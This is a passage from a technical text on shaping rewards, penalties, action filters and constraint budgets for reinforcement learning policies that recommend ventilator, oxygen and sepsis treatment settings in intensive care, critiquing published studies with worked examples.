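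Trial and error gets harder as the reward gains more terms. Prasad, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation*, trained a policy to decide every ten minutes whether to keep a patient on the ventilator and how deeply to sedate them. Their reward has seven constants. Some apply to whether measurements such as heart rate are within the desired range, and one penalises any measurement that changes by more than 20 per cent between readings. Others cover time on the ventilator, successful removal, and removal before the patient meets the hospital's criteria (FiO2 at most 50 per cent, PEEP at most 8 and SpO2 at least 88). Hospital guidelines supplied the limits but not the relative importance of the terms. Testing every combination of three values for each constant would take 2,187 training runs.

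### Inferring the weights from what clinicians did

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward that would explain recorded choices. It is attractive because doctors make these trade-offs every day without writing down any weights. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, applied the method to the seven-constant reward, using 707 MIMIC-III admissions in which patients received the sedative propofol.

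Their first method repeatedly adjusted the weights to bring the policy's average results closer to the doctors', but it never converged. They attribute this to differences in length of stay and similar factors. They then used a Bayesian version, which assumes that doctors choose each action with probability proportional to exp(αQ), so they usually but not always pick actions with high Q-values. The algorithm tries many sets of weights and favours those that make the doctors' recorded choices most likely.

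The table compares the result with equal weights and with three random sets. It shows only two of the seven constants, C4 for a patient who stays off the ventilator and C6 for one who stays on it.

| Weights | C4 (stays off) | C6 (stays on) | Agreement with doctors on ventilation (%) | Agreement on ventilation and sedation together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred from doctors | 0.12 | 0.28 | 99.7 | 53.9 |
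| All equal | 0.14 | 0.14 | 99.6 | 53.5 |
| Random set 1 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 45.7 | 23.5 |
| Random set 2 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 35.5 | 14.1 |
| Random set 3 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 34.9 | 17.2 |

The inferred weights are very different from equal weights, yet the two policies match the doctors almost equally well, so we can't tell from the records which set the doctors were closer to using. The main problem with inferring a penalty weight is that many weights can lead to the same choices, and they may lead to different ones only in the rare patients for whom the penalty matters.

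The interpretation of the weights is also doubtful. Yu, Liu and Zhao conclude from the high C6 that doctors care a lot about the cost of each additional hour on the ventilator. But the printed formula adds C6 when a patient stays on, so it rewards continuing ventilation. The table fits that reading, since C6 is at least as large as C4 in the two policies that agree with the doctors and smaller than C4 in the three that disagree. There are only five policies, and the code may differ from the formula, but the doctors' apparent priority could be the opposite of the one reported.

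Inferring the penalty weight from doctors' decisions also copies their mistakes. On sedation, the inferred policy matched 63.4 per cent of decisions for patients who needed the breathing tube more than once, but only 44.5 per cent for patients whose first removal went well. Doctors gave many of the ARDS patients described earlier more oxygen than they needed, and a weight fitted to those decisions would treat some of the excess as intentional. Inference could still give a useful starting value, especially if designers use only decisions that a panel of doctors has judged to be good.

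### Keeping only weights whose policies can be checked

In *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019) start from weights that a designer proposes and reject those that the records cannot support. A set of weights is *admissible* if its policy earns a total reward reasonably close to the clinicians' total under the same weights, and if the lower confidence limit for the policy's estimated value is not too far below the estimate. If the proposed weights fail either test, an algorithm looks for the nearest set that passes both.

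On a simulated HIV treatment task where the true reward was known, the algorithm started from weights of equal size. It moved the weight on the amount of virus from −0.33 to −0.11 (true value −0.1) and the weight on immune cells from 0.33 to 0.57 (true value 0.5).

They then applied it to the decision to take patients off the ventilator, using 6,883 MIMIC-III admissions. The reward had three penalties: for more than 48 hours on the ventilator, for having to reinsert the breathing tube, and for abnormal measurements while off the ventilator. A designer concerned only with shortening ventilation would start with weights of 1, 0 and 0. The algorithm changed these to 0.82, 0.13 and 0.05, which added some penalty for each of the two dangers of stopping ventilation too early.

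The change also made the policy easier to evaluate. The evaluation method gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembles what the policy would have done. The *effective sample size*, roughly the number of patients the estimate really depends on, rose from 2.0 to 13.3. That is still very few patients for judging a treatment policy, given that the test set has 3,883 admissions. Starting from equal weights, the effective sample size rose from 79.9 to 95.6.

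Admissible weights may not be sensible. When the designer started with a penalty only for abnormal measurements, the algorithm returned weights of 0.25, −0.06 and 0.68. The negative weight slightly rewards reinserting the tube instead of penalizing it. Designers can prevent this by fixing the signs of the weights in advance.

The closeness test was also loose. At the chosen setting, the policy's total could be anywhere from about half to ten times the clinicians'. Because the test compares totals, a policy could pass while doing slightly better for most patients and much worse for a few, a pattern that a penalty on oxygen tends to produce. The method is most useful for ruling out weights that lead far from the available evidence, but it cannot determine how much harm from oxygen a point of saturation is worth.

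### Leaving the choice of weight to the clinician

Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012), in *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, argue that data alone can't answer that question, because the answer depends on the decision-makers' values. They also object to asking for a preference first and then returning a single recommendation, because the doctor would not find out whether a slightly different preference would have changed it, or whether one of the options is never best. So they compute the best treatment for every weight and show which range of weights favours each treatment.

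With two goals, a treatment's value follows a straight line from its score on the first goal to its score on the second as weight shifts to the second. In the paper's example, four treatments score 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the first goal and 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7 on the second. The points where the lines cross show that the first treatment is best while the second goal has less than about 43 per cent of the weight, the second treatment is best from there to 75 per cent, and the fourth is best above that. The third is never best, because the second beats it on both goals. For decisions over several stages, the algorithm works backwards from the last stage and keeps track of the crossing points.

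These crossing points are break-even weights. For the man with an SpO2 of 88 who needs 72 hours of oxygen, a doctor choosing between the two plans would see "FiO2 0.7 for any weight below 0.17, FiO2 0.5 above it", and could tell at once that a weight of 0.75 is far above the break-even point.

An earlier poster, *Efficient RL with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Clinical Trial Analysis* (Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy), shows how a doctor might explain such a result in schizophrenia care, by recommending treatment 9 to a patient who would give up as many as 7 points of symptom relief for 1 point of better functioning. For a typical trial with 1,290 patients, three treatments and three stages, the calculation took 6.55 seconds and produced about 3,000 crossing points, compared with a theoretical maximum of 15 million.

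Ventilation is a harder case because Lee and colleagues' problem has 18 stages and 196 actions, and because clinicians chose the settings for medical reasons, whereas the trials Lizotte and colleagues had in mind assign treatments at random. Computing exact results for every weight is probably infeasible, but training at a series of weights gives an approximation.

*Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) does this for antibiotics. The reward gives a weight of ω to whether the drug works against the patient's infection and 1 − ω to avoiding second-line drugs, which doctors prefer to hold in reserve. Training at different values of ω produces policies that range from cautious to liberal. Each patient gets one drug choice, so the weight doesn't have to account for duration. By the break-even rule, the policy picks a second-line drug when doing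 so raises the chance of effective treatment by more than (1 − ω) / ω, which is 11 percentage points at ω = 0.9 and 25 at ω = 0.8. A hospital committee could debate these thresholds without knowing any reinforcement learning.

More recent systems train one model that takes the preference between goals as an input, so doctors could change the balance without retraining it. *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (Bansal and Sharma, 2025) compares methods of this kind on intensive care records. The two goals are survival and low use of resources, such as shorter stays. Models that treat a patient's history as a sequence and predict the next treatment had already worked with a single goal, and Bansal and Sharma found that they also worked well with several.

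If doctors could adjust the weight of the penalty on high oxygen, they could see how the recommendation for the woman with pneumonia changes as the penalty shrinks. But two doctors could then get different advice for identical patients, and they might not realise that almost no recorded cases support a setting at the end of the scale. A hospital would need to agree on a default and a permitted range, and show how many similar patients support each recommendation. Other methods adjust the weight automatically until the policy meets a fixed limit on time above the threshold, but someone still has to choose that limit.

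## Tying the penalty to the patient's condition

A penalty based only on FiO2 applies equally to patients who need high oxygen and those getting too much. A *conditional penalty* avoids this by applying to a high setting only when the patient's state doesn't justify it. Designers can add a second penalty for withholding treatment when the patient's state calls for it.

For oxygen, a simple version would be:

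penalty = λ · I(FiO2 ≥ 0.6 and SpO2 ≥ 92) + μ · I(FiO2 < 0.6 and SpO2 < 88)

Here SpO2 is the reading at the time of the decision, λ is the weight for unnecessary oxygen and μ is the weight for too little. The policy would incur no penalty for keeping the woman with pneumonia on an FiO2 of 0.7 while her SpO2 is 89. If it lowered her FiO2 to 0.5 and her SpO2 fell to 84, every further step at 0.5 would incur a penalty of μ. Designers can therefore raise λ without penalising the oxygen she needs now. But they have more thresholds to get wrong. A patient with an SpO2 of 87 on an FiO2 of 0.3 might need only 0.4, yet this formula penalises anything below 0.6.

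### Four hazards in sepsis treatment

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) added penalties of this kind to the AI Clinician, a system from Imperial College London for sepsis patients. Every four hours, it recommends one of 25 dose combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Its original reward depended only on whether the patient was alive after 90 days.

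They used expert opinion and the medical literature to define two hazards of undertreatment and two of overtreatment. Mean arterial pressure (MAP) is the average blood pressure over a heartbeat. Central venous pressure (CVP) is the pressure in the large veins near the heart, and it roughly indicates how much fluid is in the circulation. Both are measured in mmHg.

| Hazard | Patient's state | Penalised treatment | Decisions in that state | Clinicians gave the penalised treatment |
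|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low pressure | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor, and fluid at 20 mL/hour or less | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| Too little fluid | MAP of 55 or less, CVP of 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
| Too much vasopressor | MAP above 95 | More than 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Too much fluid | MAP of 75 or more, CVP of 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | More than 240 mL/hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

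Each hazard is defined by both a dose and the patient's state, so the highest vasopressor dose incurs a penalty at a MAP of 100 but not at 60.

Festor and colleagues subtracted 30 points for every decision that met one of these definitions, a figure they found by trial and error. Xu and colleagues report that earlier sepsis work scored survival as +100 and death as −100. On that scale, one penalty counts as much as a 15-percentage-point change in the chance of survival.

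The effect was smaller than such a heavy penalty might suggest. Out of 984,269 decisions, the clinicians made 21,489 unsafe ones, the original AI Clinician 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929. The penalties therefore removed 1,150 of the original policy's unsafe decisions, or 5.7 per cent. Festor and colleagues emphasise the 12 per cent reduction relative to the clinicians, but the original policy had already achieved about half of that. One possible reason for the small effect is that the AI Clinician, like the decision trees described earlier, recommends one treatment for a whole group of patients, so the penalty has less effect when only some of them have low pressure.

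(The clinicians' four counts in the table add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the reported total. Some decisions could fall under two hazards, but the round number suggests a slip in the addition.)

The retrained policy also recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, which Festor and colleagues interpret as a possible attempt to correct untreated low blood pressure. A low dose is also the smallest change that avoids the penalty, because any dose takes a decision out of the first hazard. The count of unsafe decisions therefore doesn't measure whether these patients got enough vasopressor. A penalty that shrank as the dose approached an adequate one would give the policy an incentive to recommend more than a token amount.

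Off-policy evaluation gave the original policy a value of 99.5 and the retrained one 90. These values are not directly comparable, because only the second includes the penalties. If the two policies saved equally many patients, the gap of 9.5 points would amount to roughly one penalty for every three patients. If the retrained policy incurred no penalties, the same gap would mean that its survival rate was almost 5 percentage points lower. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the harsher reward should lower the value, but they conclude that safety improved without a substantial loss of performance. To support the claim about performance, they would need to score both policies on survival alone.

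Even then, the estimates would be hard to trust. The clinicians' value was 0, which on a scale of ±100 means about half the patients die. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, put the 90-day death rate for patients like these at around 20 per cent, which would give a value closer to 60.

### When most clinicians do the "unsafe" thing

Clinicians left low blood pressure untreated in 53.7 per cent of the decisions where it occurred. Either intensive care doctors neglect dangerously low pressure more often than they treat it, or the definition includes many patients who did not need treatment.

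The second explanation probably accounts for much of the figure. Festor and colleagues trained a model to predict which patients with low blood pressure went untreated. The untreated patients tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues are short of oxygen, and they were less often sedated. Doctors may have tolerated a low reading in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Some patients near the end of life probably also remained in the data, and the records may leave out other reasons for not treating. Habli and colleagues add that a single blood pressure target does not suit every patient with sepsis.

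Untreated low pressure makes up about 70 per cent of the clinicians' unsafe decisions. If half of those decisions not to treat were sound, the penalty would push the policy towards giving drugs to thousands of patients who did not need them, and each unnecessary treatment would improve the safety score.

But a penalty should sometimes contradict common practice, because one that copied clinicians would preserve any harmful habits they have. Clinicians gave the highest dose of fluid in 37.4 per cent of decisions about patients who already had too much fluid, and they did so more often when the patient was producing little urine. Festor and colleagues say this common response may be harmful and may not help the kidneys.

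So a high rate of "unsafe" decisions is a reason to review the definition before training. Designers could ask doctors to read a sample of the untreated cases. They could also narrow the condition, for example to a MAP below 55 with raised lactate, and count again. If clinicians nearly always treat patients who meet the narrower condition, the exceptions are more likely to be mistakes. Even a rate of 2.5 per cent can include deliberate choices, since doctors sometimes raise blood pressure after bleeding around the brain.

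### Penalising low pressure, or treatment in the wrong order

Another way to discourage undertreatment is to penalise its result without restricting the dose. Adiyeke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management*, did this for 50,021 operations, with a decision every 15 minutes. The reward was +15 if the patient avoided kidney injury in the three days after surgery and −15 if not. It also fell by 1.75 points whenever MAP was below 65 or at least 20 per cent below the patient's own baseline, taken from readings in the 48 hours before surgery.

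The threshold depends on the patient's baseline. For a patient whose MAP is normally 100, the penalty starts at 80, while for one whose MAP is normally 75, the fixed limit of 65 applies. The penalty depends only on pressure, so the policy can't avoid it by giving a token dose. But the policy is also penalized for low pressure that no dose could have prevented, and the reward doesn't directly discourage excessive doses.

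In this case the penalty did not lead to more drugs overall. The policy matched the doctors' vasopressor dose in 69 per cent of decisions, and recommended a lower dose in 21 per cent and a higher one in 10 per cent.

Adiyeke and colleagues also tried a reward that gave 3 points for normal blood pressure and subtracted 3 for abnormal pressure or a sudden change. They dropped it because the policy matched the doctors' decisions less closely and higher returns were associated with more kidney injury. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' warning that rewarding blood pressure for staying in a fixed range can encourage a policy to raise it with drugs, regardless of the drugs' other effects on the patient.

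Whether a dose is justified can also depend on what the patient has already received. Liang, Pan and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness*, based their cost on international sepsis guidelines. A decision has a cost of 1 if, for example, it gives high-dose vasopressors before adequate fluids, or continues aggressive fluids after the patient has stabilised. They trained policies with and without a limit on this cost, describing the patient either by measurements alone or by measurements, clinical notes and when each was recorded.

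| Policy | Guideline violations (%) | Estimated value (FQE) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 7.9 | 0.528 |
| Measurements only, no limit | 18.2 | 0.591 |
| Measurements only, with limit | 7.8 | 0.582 |
| Fuller description, no limit | 13.1 | 0.679 |
| Fuller description, with limit | 5.3 | 0.662 |

The limit more than halved violations in both cases and lowered the estimated value only slightly. These values are easier to compare than the AI Clinician's because the reward is +1 for survival and −1 for death in every row. The fuller description by itself also reduced violations, from 18.2 to 13.1 per cent. A conditional penalty works only as well as the policy recognises the condition, so designers may gain as much from a better patient record as from a better penalty formula.

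### Learning the limit from clinicians' records

People wrote all of these conditions by hand. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, argue that a written cut-off ignores differences in what patients can tolerate. The same vasopressor dose may be safe for one patient and too high for another, and doctors judge this partly from the patient's history. Fang and colleagues therefore tried to learn the limit from doctors' decisions.

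Researchers call this *inverse constrained reinforcement learning*. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as inferring the implicit constraints that experts follow. The method resembles the inference of reward weights described earlier, but it infers what the doctors avoided.

Fang and colleagues first train a model to imitate doctors' decisions and predict how patients respond. They then set the model's target for total reward unrealistically high, which leads it to generate some treatments that doctors would not give. A second network learns to assign high penalties to the generated treatments and low penalties to the recorded ones. This network uses the patient's history as well as the current state, so it can assign different penalties to the same dose in different patients. Finally, they train a policy to earn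 reward while keeping the total penalty below a limit.

A hand-written cost, used for comparison, adds 1 for more than 2,000 mL of fluid in four hours and 1 for a vasopressor dose above 1 µg/kg/min (typical doses are 0.1 to 0.2). The table compares the resulting policies with doctors and with DDPG, a standard reinforcement learning method, trained without constraints.

| Vasopressor (µg/kg/min) | Doctors | DDPG, no constraint | Hand-written cost | Learned cost |
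|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose above 0.75 | 2.27% | 7.44% | 0% | 0% |
| Dose above 0.9 | 1.71% | 7.40% | 0% | 0% |
| Change above 0.75 between steps | 2.45% | 21.00% | 0% | 0% |
| Change above 0.9 between steps | 1.88% | 20.62% | 0% | 0% |
| Highest dose recommended | not given | not given | 0.00 | 0.11 |

With the hand-written cost function, the model gave almost none of the drug, and its highest dose was 0.0011. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the cost function treating every excess alike and ignoring differences between patients. Those are real weaknesses, but they don't explain such low doses, because a dose of 0.2 incurred no cost. The training method probably contributed.

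The paper describes the learned cost as safe without being overly conservative, but the table makes that doubtful. The learned-cost policy's highest dose is at the bottom of the typical range, so it could never give a patient in severe shock the higher doses that doctors sometimes use. The paper's figures also conflict. A policy that never exceeds 0.11 can't be much further from the doctors' doses than one that gives no drug, yet the reported typical error is 1.13 for the learned-cost policy and 0.32 for the no-drug policy. The maximum dose and the errors may have been calculated on different scales or from different versions of the policy.

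Fang and colleagues also compared the costs across four constrained learning algorithms. They took equal numbers of patients who had lived and died, then picked the half whose recorded doses were closest to the policy's. The score is the percentage of that half who survived, so 50 is what chance would give. These are the scores for fluid and vasopressor together:

| Algorithm | No cost | Hand-written | Written by GPT-4 | Learned |
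|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOCE | 51.00 | 49.40 | 50.70 | 56.15 |
| CopiDICE | 51.25 | 53.90 | 54.35 | 54.60 |
| BCQ-Lag | 49.35 | 53.69 | 57.88 | 54.49 |
| CDT | 58.90 | 57.80 | 56.35 | 60.00 |

The learned cost scored highest with three of the four algorithms. With the fourth, the best score came from a cost written by the language model GPT-4 that added a penalty for sudden changes in vasopressor dose. Most of the margins are small, and the score favours low doses because survivors are usually less sick and need less of the drug. The CDT policy with the hand-written cost gave almost no vasopressor and still scored 59.85 on vasopressor alone.

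The learned cost rises with organ failure, lactate and abnormal blood pressure, which Fang and colleagues take as evidence that it captures unsafe states. But a cost can rise with severity without identifying which treatments are harmful, and choosing a treatment requires that information. They also assume that the doctors' decisions were optimal, though they acknowledge that this may not hold. A constraint learned from the AI Clinician's data would presumably accept untreated low blood pressure, since doctors left it untreated more than half the time.

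Later work has dropped some assumptions, but most of it has not used patients. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, allow experts to have different aims. They tested their algorithm on a six-by-six grid in which one kind of traveller preferred grass, another preferred rocks, and neither could cross water. From 20 journeys, the algorithm correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked ordinary squares that nobody had visited.

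In intensive care, that error could lead the algorithm to forbid a rare treatment that a patient needs. The algorithm considers forbidding only unvisited states, so a single recorded use would be enough to keep a treatment available. But 93 per cent of the ventilator combinations in the IntelliLung project never occurred in its data, and the records can't show which of them doctors avoided as dangerous and which they never needed. *SafeQIL*, the algorithm in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), estimates how safe states are, including those the experts never visited, instead of trying to recover the constraint.

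A learned limit may also fail to transfer to another hospital. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that these methods recover the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, which can be larger than the set of failures itself. It depends on how the system behaves and what the operator can do. For example, a patient with an SpO2 of 80 on full ventilator support might be recoverable in a hospital that can oxygenate blood outside the body, but not in one that can't.

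### How a waiver can reward a fall in oxygen

A written condition is easier to inspect, but it can create an unintended incentive. The reward of Lee and colleagues counts changes in SpO2 below 95 and subtracts 0.75 for each step at high oxygen. Suppose, as a hypothetical example and not a result from a trained policy, that the designers waive that penalty whenever SpO2 is below 90 at the time of the decision.

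A patient with an oxygen saturation of 91% needs high oxygen to stay there. If she gets less, her saturation falls to 89% in one step, and high oxygen brings it back to 91% in the next.

| Plan for two steps | SpO2 | Points for changes in SpO2 | Total without the waiver | Total with the waiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep oxygen high | 91, 91, 91 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Lower it, then restore it | 91, 89, 91 | −2 + 2 = 0 | −0.75 | 0 |

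The policy loses 1.5 points if it holds her steady and none if it lets her fall and brings her back (0.02 with the discount factor of 0.99). The dip already scored better under the original penalty, because it involved one fewer step at high oxygen, and the waiver doubles the advantage. Over 72 hours the policy could repeat the cycle nine times and score 13.5 points more than by holding her steady, ignoring the discount, with the patient below 90 at every second reading.

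The simplest remedy is to penalise the low reading itself. The dip saves 1.5 points and produces one reading below 90, so subtracting more than 1.5 for each such reading makes the steady plan score higher. Designers could do this by scoring the SpO2 level at every step, as in the previous section.

They could also raise the limit for the waiver. If doctors want this patient kept at 90 or above, waiving the penalty up to 93 lets the policy hold her at 91 without penalty. The incentive to dip then moves to patients at about 94, who can fall to 92 without harm. Fading the penalty in gradually from 90 would reduce the incentive but not remove it, because holding her at 91 would still incur some penalty and the dip would not.

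A third option is to base the waiver on how well the lungs work, which the policy can't change so easily by adjusting a setting. Lee and colleagues already include one such measure, the PF ratio, among their patient features. With an oxygen pressure of 60 mmHg on an FiO2 of 0.7, her ratio is 60 ÷ 0.7, or about 86. If the pressure fell to 57 on an FiO2 of 0.5, the ratio would be 114. A waiver for ratios below 150 would cover her in both cases, so the policy would gain nothing by letting her oxygen fall. The drawback is that the ratio requires a blood sample, and a value from eight hours ago may no longer describe her lungs.

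Keeping the waiver in force for a day after any reading below 90 is less effective. It would stop the repeated cycle, but the policy could still gain by letting her reading fall below 90 once. Designers can find loopholes like this before training by running the reward code on a steady patient and on one who dips and recovers, then comparing the total rewards.

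## When to use a ban, a filter or a budget instead

A penalty reduces the reward for a setting, but the policy will still choose that setting whenever the expected reward exceeds the penalty. For oxygen, that flexibility is the reason to use a penalty. However, a penalty can't guarantee that the policy will avoid a setting, because one badly overestimated Q-value can outweigh it. An *action filter* prevents this by removing forbidden settings before the policy chooses. A *constraint budget* limits how often the policy may use a setting, and the training algorithm searches for the penalty weight that keeps the policy within that limit.

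### Bans for settings that nobody needs

The simplest filter is a ban, which removes a setting for every patient. It works well for breaths above 15 mL/kg, which the Q-learning policy of Kondrup and colleagues often recommended. Clinicians rarely choose such breaths, and some of those on record may be errors. A ban would therefore exclude very little that clinicians use, and it would still apply however wrong the Q-values were.

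A ban would not correct the Q-values. The policy would pick the allowed setting with the highest estimate, which could be 14 mL/kg if that estimate is also inflated. Designers should check which settings replace the banned ones.

A ban on an FiO2 of 0.6 or more, by contrast, would deny the sickest patients oxygen that the standard tables call for. A reasonable test for a ban is whether intensive care doctors can describe a patient who should get the setting. Recording why each setting was removed also helps. The IntelliLung team removed combinations that were absent from their records, and that absence shows a lack of evidence, not that the combinations are harmful.

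### Filters that depend on the patient's condition

A filter can also allow a setting for some patients and forbid it for others. *Guideline-informed reinforcement learning for mechanical ventilation in critical care* (den Hengst, Otten and colleagues, 2024) adds such a filter to the approach behind VentAI, using a guideline meant to protect the lungs. Den Hengst's doctoral thesis, *Learning to Behave* (2023), gives the details.

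The designers write the guideline as a list of clauses. Each clause gives ranges for measurements, settings or both, and the filter allows an action if it fits every range in at least one clause. A made-up version for oxygen could have two clauses:

1. FiO2 is below 0.6.
2. SpO2 is below 92.

For the woman with pneumonia at an SpO2 of 89, the second clause allows any FiO2. Once her SpO2 reaches 96, only the first clause can apply, so the policy has to choose an FiO2 below 0.6. This rule is the previous section's conditional penalty on unnecessary oxygen, with an infinite weight. The condition has to be right because no expected benefit can override it.

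Filters can also prevent undertreatment. Lee and colleagues' penalised tree would have turned down the woman's oxygen at an SpO2 of 84. A filter that forbids lowering FiO2 while SpO2 is below 88 would have stopped this, whatever the penalty weight.

Designers can apply the filter after training or during it. Applied afterwards, it sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and rescales the rest:

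π_C(a | s) = π(a | s) / Σ π(a′ | s), summing over the allowed actions a′

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the original policy picks action a in state s. Suppose a policy picks 12 mL/kg half the time, 8 mL/kg 30 per cent of the time and 6 mL/kg 20 per cent of the time. If the filter forbids 12, the probabilities of 8 and 6 rise to 60 and 40 per cent. The filter requires no retraining and also works on a policy that imitates clinicians.

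Den Hengst points out two drawbacks. If the original policy only picks forbidden actions in some state, nothing remains to rescale, and the designers need a fallback. Also, the Q-values are still based on forbidden actions being available later. In the made-up example below, the policy decides whether to lower a patient's PEEP, and the filter will forbid high oxygen at the next review.

| Choice now | Best Q-value at the next review, all settings | Best Q-value at the next review, allowed settings only |
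|---|---|---|
| Lower PEEP | 8 (using high oxygen) | 2 |
| Keep PEEP | 6 | 5 |

A policy trained without the filter lowers PEEP because its value estimates include the option of correcting any problem with high oxygen. The filter then blocks that correction, and the patient is left with the option worth 2. If the filter applies during training, the maximum in the Q-learning formula covers only allowed actions, so the policy keeps PEEP where it is. Filtering during training takes more computing but is the better choice whenever a forbidden setting could have served as a rescue.

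Den Hengst and colleagues reported that both versions made the policy safer with a limited loss of estimated reward. The safety gain was largely guaranteed, because they measured safety as the probability of choosing an action that the guideline allows. The small loss of reward is more informative. The filtered policy mostly chose settings close to those of the unfiltered one and avoided the extremes, so the guideline removed little that the policy relied on. Estimated mortality was either significantly lower than the clinicians' or comparable, depending on the evaluation method. The effective sample sizes were low, so few patients' records support these estimates.

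The guideline's targets for the patient's condition can't be hard limits, because patients usually fall outside them when ventilation starts, and clinicians can influence many of the measurements only indirectly or after a delay. The researchers therefore added rewards for reaching these targets, but found no positive effect. This result is a reason not to expect much from extra reward terms. It doesn't show that penalties on settings fail, because the added rewards applied to the patient's condition, and the filter handled the settings.

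The same trade-off arises in surgical robotics. According to the review *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, filters that block unsafe movements offer hard guarantees in theory, but safe limits fixed in advance can make a robot too cautious. Adaptive and probabilistic filters reduce this problem but offer a weaker guarantee.

### Limiting how far a setting can move

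Some changes are risky because they are sudden, even if the new setting would be acceptable for another patient. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, addressed this with a filter based on the current setting. They trained policies to choose PEEP and FiO2 settings once an hour, using data from 1,118 admissions of ventilated COVID-19 patients in the Netherlands.

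The "king-knight" rule lets the policy raise or lower PEEP and FiO2 by at most one band each at a time, like a king moving on a chessboard. It also restricts when the policy may recommend stopping ventilation. For a patient who is not on a ventilator, it allows any setting.

This prevents large swings in settings, and a doctor can understand the rule immediately, but it also slows rescue. Suppose the woman with pneumonia is on 50 per cent oxygen and suddenly needs pure oxygen. The policy can recommend only 60 to 80 per cent now and 80 to 100 per cent an hour later, or four hours later if her settings are reviewed every four hours. Roggeveen and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can exclude the best action, including a jump from low to much higher settings, and that a clinician's choice may then be better than the policy's. Their main results pool restricted and unrestricted policies, so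 they don't show how much the rule reduces performance.

A step limit also does not cap the final setting, so a policy could reach pure oxygen within a few hours and stay there for days. If designers applied the same rule to tidal volume, the policy could lower a dangerous 14 mL/kg only one band at a time. A safer version would allow any reduction in tidal volume, and any increase in oxygen while SpO2 is low.

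### How a budget sets the penalty weight

A budget limits total use and leaves individual decisions open. Researchers call this a *constrained Markov decision process*. Each step has a reward r and a separate cost c, for example 1 for a step at high oxygen and 0 otherwise. The task is to find the policy π that

maximises R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ κ

where R(π) is the expected total reward, C(π) is the expected average cost per step, and κ is the budget. With κ at 0.10, the policy may use high oxygen in 10 per cent of steps on average.

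The usual way to solve this is to turn the constraint back into a penalty, using a formula called the *Lagrangian*:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − κ)

The *Lagrange multiplier* λ acts as a penalty weight, but the algorithm sets it:

1. Start with a weight, often zero.
2. Train the policy for a while with that weight.
3. Estimate the policy's average cost.
4. Change the weight to λ + η(C − κ), or to zero if the result is negative. Here η is a step size that the designers choose.
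5. Repeat until the weight settles.

The weight rises while the cost exceeds the budget and falls while the cost is below it. Here is a made-up run with a budget of 0.10 and a step size of 2:

| Round | Weight | Share of steps at high oxygen | Over or under budget | Next weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.38 | +0.28 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.18 | +0.08 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.12 | +0.02 | 0.76 |
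| 4 | 0.76 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.74 |

The weight settles near 0.75, which gives roughly the same policy as a fixed penalty of 0.75, so the earlier break-even rule still applies. With a budget, the designers don't have to search for a weight, but the policy still makes the same kind of trade-off between patients.

The procedure doesn't always settle on a weight. Lee and colleagues' five-level tree gave high oxygen in 99 per cent of steps without penalties and in none with them. If a small change in weight moves a tree from one extreme to the other, the weight could go up and down indefinitely, and the use of high oxygen would never come near 10 per cent. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) cites such instability as a reason to avoid Lagrangian methods.

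Offline training adds another problem at step 3, because the algorithm can only estimate the new policy's cost from past records. If the estimate is too low, the policy exceeds its budget without anyone noticing.

### Ten patients and a 10 per cent budget

Ten patients are each on a ventilator for 72 hours, or 18 steps. One, the woman with pneumonia, needs high oxygen throughout, and the other nine never need it.

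A 10 per cent budget shared by all ten patients allows high oxygen for 18 of their 180 steps, exactly the number required by the one patient who needs it. A separate 10 per cent budget for each patient allows her 1.8 steps, which in practice means one. She would get four hours of high oxygen in three days, while the other nine patients' allowances would go unused.

So a group budget is clearly better for oxygen, but it doesn't ensure that she is treated. Suppose that each of the other nine would gain 2 points of SpO2 from eight hours of high oxygen. Together they would use 18 steps, the same number as she would. If the reward counts changes in SpO2, treating them earns 18 points, while raising her from 84 to 90 earns 6. The best policy within the budget therefore gives all the high oxygen to the nine and none to her. Her break-even weight is 6 ÷ 18, or 0.33, and theirs is 1. The multiplier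 settles between the two.

Scoring the SpO2 level at each step would remove this bias against patients who need more steps. But the patients would still need 36 steps and the budget would allow only 18, so the policy would have to refuse half of those steps.

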